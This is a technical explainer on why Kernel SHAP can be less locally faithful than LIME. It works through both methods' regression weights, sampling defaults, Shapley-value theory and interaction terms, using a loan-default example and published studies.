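# Why Kernel SHAP can be less faithful than LIME

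## How LIME explains one prediction with a local linear model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and Kernel SHAP are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both alter the input many times, record the model's output for each altered copy and fit a weighted linear regression to the results, whose coefficients are the explanation. They differ mainly in how they weight the copies. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original input, while Kernel SHAP uses weights that make the coefficients equal Shapley values, the shares that a rule from game theory assigns when dividing a payoff among players. A linear fit to a non-linear function depends on which points count most, so the weights affect how well the explanation describes the model.

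*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME and demonstrated it on text and images. LIME's public software library also handles tables. By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited the original paper, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants.

### A prediction and its explanation

Suppose a bank has a model that takes ten columns of data about a loan applicant and outputs the probability of default. For one applicant it outputs 0.30, and a loan officer wants to know why. She treats the model as a *black box*, which means she can submit any row of data and see the output but does not look inside. The applicant's row is the *instance*. LIME fits a *surrogate*, a simple model (here a linear one) that imitates the black box around the instance. Each coefficient of the surrogate is an *attribution*,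 the number the explanation assigns to one feature, such as income.

Suppose also that only two of the ten columns matter. The applicant's debt is in the top quarter of the bank's records and her income is in the bottom quarter. The model outputs 0.05 for people with neither trait, 0.10 for people with only one, and 0.30 for people with both. Each trait on its own adds 0.05, so adding both effects to the initial 0.05 gives only 0.15. The other 0.15 is an *interaction*, a part of the output that depends on the two features jointly. A linear surrogate has one coefficient per feature and no term for an interaction. The regression has to spread the interaction over the coefficients and the intercept or leave some of it out, and the weights determine how much goes into each and how much is left out.

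"Faithful" has two common meanings for such explanations. It can mean that the surrogate's outputs match the black box's outputs for inputs near the instance, which is called *local fidelity*. It can also mean that changing the features the explanation ranks highest changes the prediction most. An explanation can have one property without the other. For example, a surrogate may correctly rank debt and income highest but predict 0.22 for an applicant to whom the black box gives 0.30. An explanation can be faithful in either sense even if the bank's model is wrong about the applicant.

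Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME around local fidelity. They accept that no explanation can be completely faithful short of a full description of the model, and ask instead that it match the model's behaviour in the vicinity of the instance. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate that attains the minimum

$$\min_{g \in G}\ \bigl[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\bigr]$$

where $x$ is the instance, $f$ is the black box and $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$ of simple models. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. In the 2016 paper it rules out any surrogate with more than a fixed number of features. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate imitates the black box, and for linear surrogates it is a weighted sum of squared errors:

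$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the instance in the format the black box takes as input, and $z'$ is the same copy written as a string of ones and zeros. $D$ is a distance. The *weighting kernel* $\pi_x$ sets how much each copy counts, and $\sigma$ is its width. A small $\sigma$ makes the weight fall off quickly with distance.

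Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the instance.

### From one row to 5,000

The objective does not specify how to alter a row of a table or how to measure distance. The library's source file for tables, *lime tabular*, defines both.

The library first cuts every numerical column into four bins at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data. It stores the mean and standard deviation of the training values in each bin. Because of the binning, the loan officer gets an attribution for a range, such as "debt above 18,000", rather than for "debt".

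Next the library generates 5,000 rows, the first of which is the instance itself. To fill in a numeric column in each of the other rows, it picks a bin at random, weighted by the bin's share of the training rows (about a quarter each), and draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. For a categorical column, such as type of employment, it draws a category according to its frequency in the training data. It draws each column independently, so the new rows don't preserve correlations between columns.

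Each row now has two versions. The black box receives the actual values and returns 5,000 predictions. The regression receives a coded version, with a 1 in each column where the row falls in the same bin as the instance and a 0 everywhere else, so the instance itself is coded as all ones.

The distance between a sampled row and the instance is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their codes. If $m$ columns differ, that distance is $\sqrt{m}$. The default kernel width is $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of columns, which comes to 2.37 for the ten-column loan table. The code also takes a square root that the published kernel lacks, so the weight of a row is

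$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 0.75\sqrt{d}$$

With ten columns, a row that differs from the instance in one column has weight 0.91, a row that differs in five has weight 0.64, and a row that differs in all ten still has weight 0.41.

The library then chooses which features to keep, by default at most ten. According to the LIME documentation, if the user asks for six features or fewer, the library adds them one by one, each time taking the feature that most improves the fit. Above six, it fits a regression on all the features and keeps those with the largest coefficients. (The 2016 paper used the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero.) The loan table has only ten columns, so the default drops nothing. With a wider table, the library drops columns at this step, and the surrogate loses some of its ability to match the black box.

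In the last step, LIME fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. It returns the coefficients, the intercept, the surrogate's prediction for the instance, and an R² score, which is the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The library computes this score on the same weighted sample it used to fit the surrogate, so the score measures the fit near the instance only if that sample lies near the instance.

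Published descriptions disagree on whether LIME samples around the instance. Ribeiro and colleagues write that it does. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) describes draws from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset, independent of the instance. By default, the code does neither. It bins numerical columns and draws from the bins according to their training frequencies, so the instance affects only how the samples are coded and weighted. If the user switches binning off, the code draws from a normal distribution centred on each column's training mean, or on the instance if the user also sets `sample_around_instance`. That option has no effect on numerical columns when binning is on.

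### How local the default neighbourhood is

By default, LIME samples from a large region around the applicant, despite the word "local". Each sampled value has about a 1/4 chance of landing in the applicant's bin, so the average row differs from hers in 7.5 of the ten columns. About 92% of the rows differ in more than half of the columns, and only about 18 of the 5,000 rows differ in three or fewer. The chance that at least one sampled row shares all ten of her bins is about 1 in 200.

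The weights are supposed to correct for this, and at the default width they hardly do. Each changed column multiplies a row's weight by the same factor, 0.915 in the ten-column table. In a large sample, the weighted regression is therefore equivalent to an unweighted one on rows in which each column keeps the applicant's bin with probability

$$q = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.915} \approx 0.267$$

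instead of 0.25. Weighting brings the average number of changed columns down from 7.5 to 7.3. The bins blur things further, because any value within a quartile counts as no change at all, while a value just across the edge counts as a full one.

Laugel and colleagues showed that a wide neighbourhood can make LIME capture the overall shape of a model's decision boundary but miss its local shape. They trained a random forest on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in two dimensions, and used LIME to explain three predictions in different parts of the plane. The surrogates' boundaries had similar slopes in all three places, although the forest's own boundary ran in clearly different directions. For one of the points, the LIME boundary sloped upwards where the nearest stretch of the forest's boundary sloped downwards. They also compared each surrogate with the forest inside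 circles of growing radius around the instance, and the two agreed less in the small circles than in the large ones. The plotted LIME boundaries are straight sloping lines, which a surrogate on binned features cannot produce, so the experiment probably ran with binning off. With binning on, which is the default, LIME's sampling is no more local, since it also covers the whole range of the data.

### What the coefficients measure

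Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to as the number of sampled rows grows. They analysed the default procedure with all columns numerical, equally likely bins, no feature selection and no ridge penalty. Leaving out the penalty changes little at the usual settings. The default penalty has strength 1, against thousands of squared errors. Their one assumption about the black box is that its output is bounded. For feature $j$, with $p$ bins per column, the limit is

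$$\beta_j = c^{-d}\left\{\frac{-pc}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f(x)] + \frac{p^2c^2}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f(x)]\right\}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{p} + \left(1-\frac{1}{p}\right)e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where $x$ now stands for a randomly sampled row, $\pi$ for its weight and $z_j$ for its code in column $j$. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. The quantity $1/(pc)$ is the probability $q$ from above, and substituting it in gives

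$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid z_j = 0]$$

LIME's attribution for a feature is the black box's weighted average output over rows that share the instance's bin for that feature, minus its weighted average output over rows that do not.

In the loan example, 26.7% of the rows that share the applicant's debt bin, by weight, also share her income bin. The black box outputs 0.30 for those rows and 0.10 for the rest, an average of 0.153. Among rows outside her debt bin, it outputs 0.10 and 0.05 in the same proportions, an average of 0.063. By the formula, the attribution for debt is the difference, 0.09. Income also gets 0.09, and the other eight columns get zero. With an intercept of 0.04, the surrogate predicts 0.22 for the applicant, well short of the black box's 0.30. Rows with both high debt and low income, including the applicant's, make up only about 7%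 of the weighted sample, so fitting them badly adds little to the regression's error.

Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME has several reassuring properties. A feature that the black box does not use gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. The explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, and a small change to the black box changes the coefficients only slightly. If the black box is linear, each LIME coefficient is the true coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's average value in the instance's bin and its average in the other bins.

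But that factor can be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model of ten features with data spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins per column, the coefficients came out as expected. When they switched to five bins without changing the model or the instance, the instance fell in the middle bin of every column, where the higher and lower bins balance out, and all the coefficients dropped to nearly zero.

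Binning also means that LIME gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to every instance in the same combination of bins. Two almost identical applicants can get quite different explanations if they fall on either side of a bin edge. The surrogate also cannot match the black box's output for every instance, because the output varies within a combination of bins while the surrogate's prediction stays the same. Kernel SHAP, by contrast, requires its surrogate to match the black box's output exactly at the instance being explained.

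LIME has a further problem with trees and other models built from rectangular regions. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a two-dimensional tree on a function that is flat except for a single bump. They explained an instance that was far from the bump but shared the bump's bin in the first column. LIME gave that column a large positive attribution, although the function is flat around the instance. The kernel counts mismatched bins without measuring how far away they are, so a distant row can have a high weight. Garreau and von Luxburg do not consider this desirable, and suggest a distance that depends on more than the ones and zeros. They add that such alignments are rarer, and the artefacts less visible, in tables with many columns.

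### The choice of kernel width

Narrowing the kernel to make LIME more local changes the coefficients only when features interact, provided binning is on and the sample is large. In Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, if the black box is a sum of single-feature effects, the other columns contribute equally to both averages and cancel out. When features do interact, changing the width can even reverse a coefficient's sign, because a feature may raise the output among rows similar to the instance and lower it across the whole population. Garreau and von Luxburg found such a reversal in a kernel regression model trained on wine data.

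The difficulty is that a narrow kernel leaves the regression with very little data. For the ten-column loan table the default sampling scheme gives these expected values:

| Kernel width | Average number of changed columns, after weighting | Total weight of 5,000 sampled rows |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.5 | 4,970 |
| 2.37 (default) | 7.3 | 2,590 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 151 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.14 |

At a width of 0.5, the neighbourhood is finally fairly local, but the sampled rows have a smaller total weight than the instance, which has a weight of 1. Their total weight is also smaller than the ridge penalty, so the penalty shrinks every coefficient close to zero. The data's remaining influence comes from a handful of rows that happened to fall near the instance, so a second run with new random draws can give a different result.

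Garreau and von Luxburg state that the coefficients tend to zero as the width shrinks, and their experiments agree. However, their formula for the regression without a penalty does not lead to that limit, and they prove that for a linear black box the coefficients do not depend on the width. The ridge penalty, which their experiments include, is the more likely cause. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory. This is good advice for getting stable numbers, but it keeps the neighbourhood wide. In the limit of very large widths, every row has the same weight and the kernel has no effect.

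In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found the same problem with binning turned off. They explained a random forest trained on a wine dataset and varied only the width. At a width of 0.1, every attribution was zero because nearly all the weight was on the instance itself. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed LIME's ranking of the features. For the two instances they plotted, the surrogate never reproduced more than 60% of the variation in the forest's outputs, and the fit did not improve steadily as the width grew or shrank. They give 0.75 as the library's default, but this is true only of a table with one column. They also cite the OptiLIME paper, which proposes a procedure for choosing the width and reports that explanations become less stable as the width shrinks.

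This kind of instability is a common complaint about LIME. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. Knab and colleagues list stability, locality and fidelity among the method's recurring problems and note that a remedy for one often affects the others. More samples would help but would require more queries to the black box. The share of nearby rows shrinks exponentially as columns are added, so a wide table soon requires a very large number of queries.

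Another remedy is to change where the samples are drawn rather than how they are weighted. Laugel and colleagues find the nearest point at which the black box changes its decision and sample evenly around it. They compared this method with default LIME and with LIME using a narrower kernel, its width tuned to each dataset. They scored agreement with the black box very close to the instance, where 1 is perfect. On half-moons, default LIME scored 0.89 and tuned LIME scored 0.96. On four real datasets, tuning raised the score by at most 0.03 and lowered it by 0.02 on one. Their method scored between 0.79 and 0.98 on the real datasets, against 0.64 to 0.86 for default LIME. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since both its training samples and the test points fill small spheres. Even so, the small gains from tuning on the real datasets suggest that reweighting a population-wide sample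 improves local agreement only slightly.

S-LIME, by Gaudel and colleagues, similarly draws the samples from a distribution centred on the instance, uses the width to set its spread, and weights all the samples equally. For a smooth black box, the coefficients then approach its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Gaudel and colleagues tested both methods on models whose important features they knew. On the Compas dataset, with a logistic regression as the black box, LIME found 52% of those features on average and S-LIME found all of them. With decision trees, the two methods performed about equally. A tree's output is constant within each region, so samples very close to the instance usually show no slope, and only a wider neighbourhood is informative.

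LIME's default neighbourhood also differs between implementations. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the LIME library, sets the width to 25 regardless of the number of columns, which effectively removes distance weighting for the loan table. Garreau and von Luxburg mention two other packages, one that builds separate bins for each instance and another, iml, that does no binning.

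## How Kernel SHAP changes LIME's regression

Kernel SHAP (SHAP stands for "Shapley Additive exPlanations") keeps LIME's weighted regression, but the user no longer chooses a kernel width. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived the weights from the properties they wanted the coefficients to have.

### Coalitions and Shapley values

Kernel SHAP treats a prediction as the payoff of a game in which the features are the players. A *coalition* is a set of features that keep the instance's values while the others count as missing. It can be written as a string of ones and zeros, like LIME's codes. The *value function* $v(S)$ is the black box's output when only the features in coalition $S$ are present.

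Most models cannot take a row with gaps in it, so the value function needs a rule for filling in the missing features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, distinguish three common rules. The simplest takes the missing values from one fixed reference row. The marginal rule takes them from many rows, the *background data*, and averages the outputs:

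$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the instance's values for the features in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ holds background values for the rest. The conditional rule averages only over values that are plausible given $x_S$, so it never pairs a retired applicant with an age of 25, for example. The marginal and conditional rules agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional rule, then assume independence to make the computation manageable, which gives the marginal rule.

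In the loan example, suppose the background data is a single applicant with neither high debt nor low income. The value function is then 0.05 with both features missing, 0.10 with only debt or only income present, and 0.30 with both. Debt adds 0.05 if it is added before income, but 0.20 if it is added after, because the interaction then takes effect. The *Shapley value* averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added, so debt gets 0.125, and income gets the same. Together they account for the full 0.25 difference in output between this applicant and the reference applicant. The other eight columns never change the output, so they get zero.

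For $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of the $M!$ possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With ten features there are 1,024 coalitions to evaluate, and with 20 there are more than a million.

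### The argument for Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee require an explanation to have three properties.

*Local accuracy* means that the attributions and the intercept add up to the black box's output for the instance. The intercept has to be $v(\varnothing)$, the output with every feature missing. Without that condition, adding a constant to a LIME surrogate could make it locally accurate.

*Missingness* means that a feature absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero. It matters for text, where a word may not occur in the document. In a complete table every column is present, so the property has no effect.

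*Consistency* concerns a change of model. Suppose the bank retrains its model and debt now adds at least as much as before to every coalition. Debt's attribution should then not go down. In symbols, if

$$v'(S\cup\{i\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$$

for every coalition $S$, then $\phi'_i \ge \phi_i$.

Lundberg and Lee's first theorem is that Shapley values are the only attributions with local accuracy, missingness and consistency. It builds on a result Peyton Young proved for cooperative games in 1985. The theorem covers LIME because LIME's surrogate is a sum of one term per feature. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers chose its kernel, loss and penalty heuristically, and that these choices do not yield Shapley values. Since LIME satisfies missingness, it must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

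Lundberg and Lee's statement of the theorem omits *symmetry*, which Young's proof also needs. Symmetry requires that two features with identical effects get identical attributions. Lundberg and Lee had listed it as an assumption in an earlier paper, but in 2017 they argued that it follows from consistency. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a counterexample, a rule that removes the features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output. This rule is locally accurate and consistent, but it is not the Shapley value. In the loan example, removing debt first gives debt 0.20 and income 0.05, although the two are interchangeable. Adding a suitably worded symmetry requirement repairs the theorem.

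The repair helps to identify the property LIME still lacks, which is local accuracy. In the loan example, LIME's surrogate gives 0.22 where the black box gives 0.30, and for people with neither trait it gives 0.04 where the black box gives 0.05. With its default settings and a large sample, LIME is consistent. By Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, its attribution for a column is a weighted average of what that column adds to each coalition, where a "missing" column is one whose value falls in another bin. The weights are positive and do not depend on the black box, so the attribution cannot fall if every term in the average rises or stays the same. LIME also treats interchangeable columns alike when their bins are equally likely.

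Local accuracy is a much narrower requirement than local fidelity. It fixes the surrogate's output for the instance and for the all-missing case, but doesn't limit its errors on rows where only some features are missing. People who want the attributions to add up to the prediction have good reason to insist on local accuracy, but those who want to know how the model treats similar applicants have less reason to.

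The theorem also takes the value function as given. In *Shapley, LIME and SHAP*, Pei (2018) finds the choice of game less well justified than the use of Shapley values once a game is chosen. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers.

### The human-judgement study

Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human judgement. They assumed that a good explanation of a simple model should match the one given by people who understand it. They recruited paid online participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

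Thirty people considered a sickness score based on two symptoms. The score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. The participants divided the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms. Another 52 people read a story about three men whose joint profit depended on the best result among them. The men got five, four and zero questions right, so they earned $5. The participants divided this profit among the men.

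A fever adds 5 points if it comes first and takes away 3 if it comes after the cough, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. The cough's is also 1. In the story, either of the two better players could have earned the first $4, so they split it. The last dollar goes to the first man, so the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee took the most common answer in each group and found that it agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with the other methods they tested, LIME and DeepLIFT (a method for neural networks).

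This is evidence that people find Shapley values a natural way to divide credit. But the task asked people to divide the output, and people dividing $5 will usually hand out all $5, so the task favoured methods with local accuracy. The examples also had only two or three inputs and an obvious zero point, unlike a table of loan applicants.

The sickness score also shows how credit can differ from local behaviour. For a patient with both symptoms, removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. A distance-weighted regression that halves a row's weight for each missing symptom would give each symptom a coefficient of −1/3, while the Shapley value is +1. The negative sign correctly predicts that the score would rise if the cough went away, but the study did not ask participants about that.

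### The Shapley kernel

To get Shapley values out of LIME's regression, Lundberg and Lee set the complexity penalty to zero, kept the squared error and replaced the distance kernel with the *Shapley kernel*. It depends only on the number $s$ of features in the coalition:

$$k(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

When $s = 0$ or $s = M$, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. An infinite weight in a regression means that the fit must pass exactly through the point. One can get the same result by giving the other coalitions their finite weights and imposing two *endpoint constraints*, as Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the problem:

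$$\min_{\phi_0,\dots,\phi_M}\ \sum_{0<|S|<M} k(|S|)\Bigl(\phi_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i = v(N)$$

Some programs give the endpoints a very large weight instead of using the constraints. *Simple Kernel SHAP*, a notebook from the SHAP project, uses a weight of 10,000, which makes the fit at the endpoints very close but not exact.

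In the loan example, leaving out the eight irrelevant columns gives $M = 2$. The constraints set the intercept to 0.05 and make the two coefficients add up to 0.25. The only coalitions left are debt alone and income alone, and the surrogate would fit each one exactly if that feature's coefficient were 0.05. The two coalitions have equal weight, so the regression sets both coefficients to 0.125, which is the Shapley value. The surrogate is now exact for the applicant and for the reference applicant. But for someone with just one of the two traits, it predicts 0.175 and the black box outputs 0.10.

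### Why the regression returns Shapley values

The idea predates LIME, and *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2018) traces it to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. They approximated a game by a simpler one in which each player contributes a fixed amount. The contributions had to add up to the total payoff, and each coalition's weight depended only on its size. Charnes and colleagues solved this problem for all positive weights of this kind and found that one choice gives the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee noticed the parallel while preparing their 2017 paper and credit it in a footnote. Hammer and Holzman, also cited by Faigle and Grabisch, weighted all coalitions equally and dropped the constraint on the total. Their solution was the *Banzhaf value*, a player's unweighted average effect over all coalitions.

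A rearrangement makes the Shapley kernel easier to understand:

$$k(s) = \frac{1}{M\binom{M-2}{s-1}}$$

For any two features, such as debt and income, the binomial coefficient is the number of coalitions of size $s$ that contain debt but not income. Only coalitions that contain exactly one of the two features help the regression tell them apart. The kernel weights each coalition by the reciprocal of this coefficient, so every coalition size has the same total influence on the comparison. Faigle and Grabisch print the weight as the coefficient itself, but the reciprocal is correct, as in Pei's derivation.

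The proof can build on this. At the minimum, the slope of the squared error has to be the same with respect to every coefficient, because the constraint applies to all of them equally. Subtracting the condition for feature $j$ from the condition for feature $i$ cancels the terms for all the other features and leaves

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \binom{M-2}{|T|}^{-1}\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

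Subtracting one feature's Shapley formula from another's gives the same expression, so the regression coefficients and the Shapley values have the same pairwise differences. They also have the same sum, because the endpoint constraints set the sum of the coefficients to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, and Shapley values add up to that amount. Since the pairwise differences and the sum together determine every value, each coefficient equals the corresponding Shapley value.

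The finite weights determine how far apart the attributions are, and the endpoint constraints determine their total. Kernel SHAP changes both parts of LIME's regression, so the kernel's shape alone cannot explain every difference between the two methods.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes the result geometrically. Among the linear functions that satisfy the constraints, the one closest to the value function has the Shapley values as its coefficients. Distance here means the weighted squared error over coalitions, so which function is closest depends on the coalition weights.

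### Which coalitions count most

With ten features, there are 1,022 coalitions apart from the two endpoints. The Shapley kernel distributes its finite weight among them as follows:

| Features present | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Share of finite weight | Share under equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 0.1 | 39% | 2% |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 0.0125 | 22% | 9% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 0.0036 | 17% | 23% |
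| 4 or 6 | 420 | 0.0018 | 15% | 41% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 7% | 25% |

A coalition with one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a coalition with five. One justification is that coalitions of one or nine isolate a single feature. A coalition with only debt present shows what debt does alone, and one with only debt missing shows what debt adds to everything else. Mid-sized coalitions mix the effects of many features.

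The kernel is symmetric, so a coalition with nearly every feature missing gets the same weight as one with nearly every feature present. In the loan table, a row with the applicant's debt and someone else's values in the other nine columns has a weight of 0.1, and so does a row that matches her in every column except debt. LIME's kernel gives the second row, which is closer to her, about twice the weight of the first at the default width and about 55 times the weight at a width of 1. Pei notes that the weights that produce Shapley values are high both very near the instance and very far from it, so they don't penalise distance as LIME's do.

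Neither the Shapley kernel nor LIME's default neighbourhood is local in this sense. Rows that match the applicant's bins in exactly nine of the ten columns have about 0.005% of the total weight in LIME's sample. Coalitions with nine features present have almost 20% of Kernel SHAP's finite weight, and the applicant's own row has infinite weight. Kernel SHAP thus gives far more weight to close matches than default LIME does, but it gives just as much to coalitions with one or no features present. This symmetry puts Kernel SHAP at a disadvantage mainly against versions of LIME that sample near the instance.

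Lundberg and Lee tested whether the choice of kernel matters in their first paper on the subject, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). They explained one prediction from a decision tree that used all ten of its features and one from a tree that used only 3 of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times. LIME and the Shapley regression gave effects of noticeably different sizes for the sparse tree, and some effects in opposite directions for the dense tree. Lundberg and Lee attribute this to the kernel, but they ran LIME from its public library, which also samples and codes rows in its own way, so the kernel may not be the only cause.

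### The algorithm as run

SLDS LMU's lecture slides, *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation) Values*, break Kernel SHAP into five steps: sample coalitions, turn them into rows and query the model, compute the weights, fit the linear model, and return the coefficients. The public SHAP library supplies the details that the slides leave out.

The user first supplies background data. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference row or a summary made by clustering for larger ones.

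The library then chooses the coalitions, evaluating up to $2M + 2048$ of them by default. For the ten-column loan table, this limit is 2,068, which is more than the 1,022 coalitions that exist. *RelShap* (2026) explains that the algorithm enumerates every coalition when the limit allows. The default limit is high enough for tables of up to 11 columns, and for these the regression gives exact Shapley values relative to the chosen background data. The *KernelShap* implementation in Captum, another library, takes only 25 samples by default, so the same table may get an exact answer from one library and a rough estimate from the other.

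Wider tables require sampling. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, examined how version 0.46.0 of the library does it. The library starts with the smallest and largest coalitions and includes every coalition of a given size if the sampling budget would draw each one at least once on average. With 20 columns and the default budget of 2,088, it includes all 420 coalitions with 1, 2, 18 or 19 features. These 420, out of about a million possible coalitions, have 45% of the finite weight.

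The library draws the rest at random. It picks a size with probability proportional to the total kernel weight of that size, then picks uniformly among the coalitions of that size. It usually adds the complement as well, the coalition in which present and missing features trade places. Because this sampling already favors heavily weighted sizes, the regression weights each sampled coalition by how often the library drew it and does not apply the kernel again.

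Next the library converts each coalition into rows that the black box can take as input. For the coalition of debt and income, it copies each background row once and overwrites those two columns with the applicant's values. $v(S)$ is the average of the black box's predictions for these copies. With 100 background rows, the 1,022 coalitions of the loan table need 102,200 predictions, compared with LIME's 5,000. The main advantage of the regression is that each coalition's value helps to estimate all the attributions at once. Lundberg and Lee found that the regression needed fewer model evaluations than direct sampling of the Shapley formula for similar accuracy.

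The last step is to solve the constrained regression, for which Covert and Lee give a closed formula. Write $z_k$ for the string of ones and zeros of the $k$-th of $n$ coalitions drawn in proportion to the kernel, and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones. Then

$$\hat\phi = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b - v(N) + v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

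$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k z_k^\top, \qquad \hat b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k\,\bigl(v(z_k) - v(\varnothing)\bigr)$$

The term $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$ is the ordinary least-squares solution with the intercept fixed at $v(\varnothing)$. The remaining term adjusts the coefficients so that they add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. This makes the total exact even when the sample is small and the individual attributions are poor estimates. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the library has drawn enough coalitions.

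The library can also drop features before the final fit. According to its documentation, since version 0.47.0 it has selected ten features by default, using a lasso-based procedure. The loan table has only ten columns, so the library keeps them all. In a wider table, the remaining columns get zero, and the ten selected ones must still account for the whole difference between the prediction and the background average. Lundberg and Lee's theorem assumes that no features are dropped, so on a table with more than ten relevant columns the default output is not the Shapley values, even if the library evaluates every coalition.

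## What the Shapley weights do to feature interactions

LIME and Kernel SHAP differ in more than their weights, so to isolate the effect of the weights, suppose that both regressions use the same value function, which assigns an output to each coalition. If the black box is a sum of single-feature effects, the weights make no difference, because a linear surrogate can match every coalition exactly. The weights matter only when features interact, and more when many features interact at once.

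### Interactions as separate terms

Any value function can be written as a sum with one term for each group of features:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} a(T), \qquad a(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R)$$

The number $a(T)$ is the part of the output that appears only when all the features in $T$ are present and that no smaller group accounts for. Game theorists call $a$ the Möbius transform of $v$. With $z = 1$ for a present feature and $z = 0$ for a missing one, the loan example becomes

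$$v = 0.05 + 0.05\,z_{\text{debt}} + 0.05\,z_{\text{income}} + 0.15\,z_{\text{debt}}\,z_{\text{income}}$$

In the same notation, the sickness score from Lundberg and Lee's human-judgement study is $5z_{\text{fever}} + 5z_{\text{cough}} - 8z_{\text{fever}}z_{\text{cough}}$.

Each term contributes its full amount if all its features are present and nothing otherwise. A term's order, $t$, is the number of features in it.

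Faigle and Grabisch prove that a least-squares approximation with linear constraints depends linearly on the game it approximates. We can therefore fit the surrogate to each term of the game separately and add up the coefficients. To compare two kernels, we only need to know what share of a term each kernel gives to each of the term's features.

### The share each feature gets

The Shapley kernel divides a term of order $t$ equally among its features, so each gets $1/t$ of it. If features are added one at a time in random order, the term takes effect only when the last of its $t$ features is added, and each of them is equally likely to be last.

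Now suppose the regression weights coalitions as if each feature were present independently with probability $p$. A feature's coefficient is then the average output with the feature present minus the average output with it missing. The term is off whenever the feature is missing. When the feature is present, the term is on only if the other $t-1$ features are present too, so the feature's share is the probability of that, $p^{t-1}$. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) derives this formula, building on earlier work by Ding and colleagues.

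Equal weights are the case $p = 1/2$, so each feature gets $1/2^{t-1}$. The coefficients are then the Banzhaf values, as Hammer and Holzman showed in 1992. In symbols, the three rules are

$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}} = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{a(T)}{t}, \qquad \phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}} = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{a(T)}{2^{t-1}}, \qquad \phi_i^{(p)} = \sum_{T \ni i} p^{\,t-1} a(T)$$

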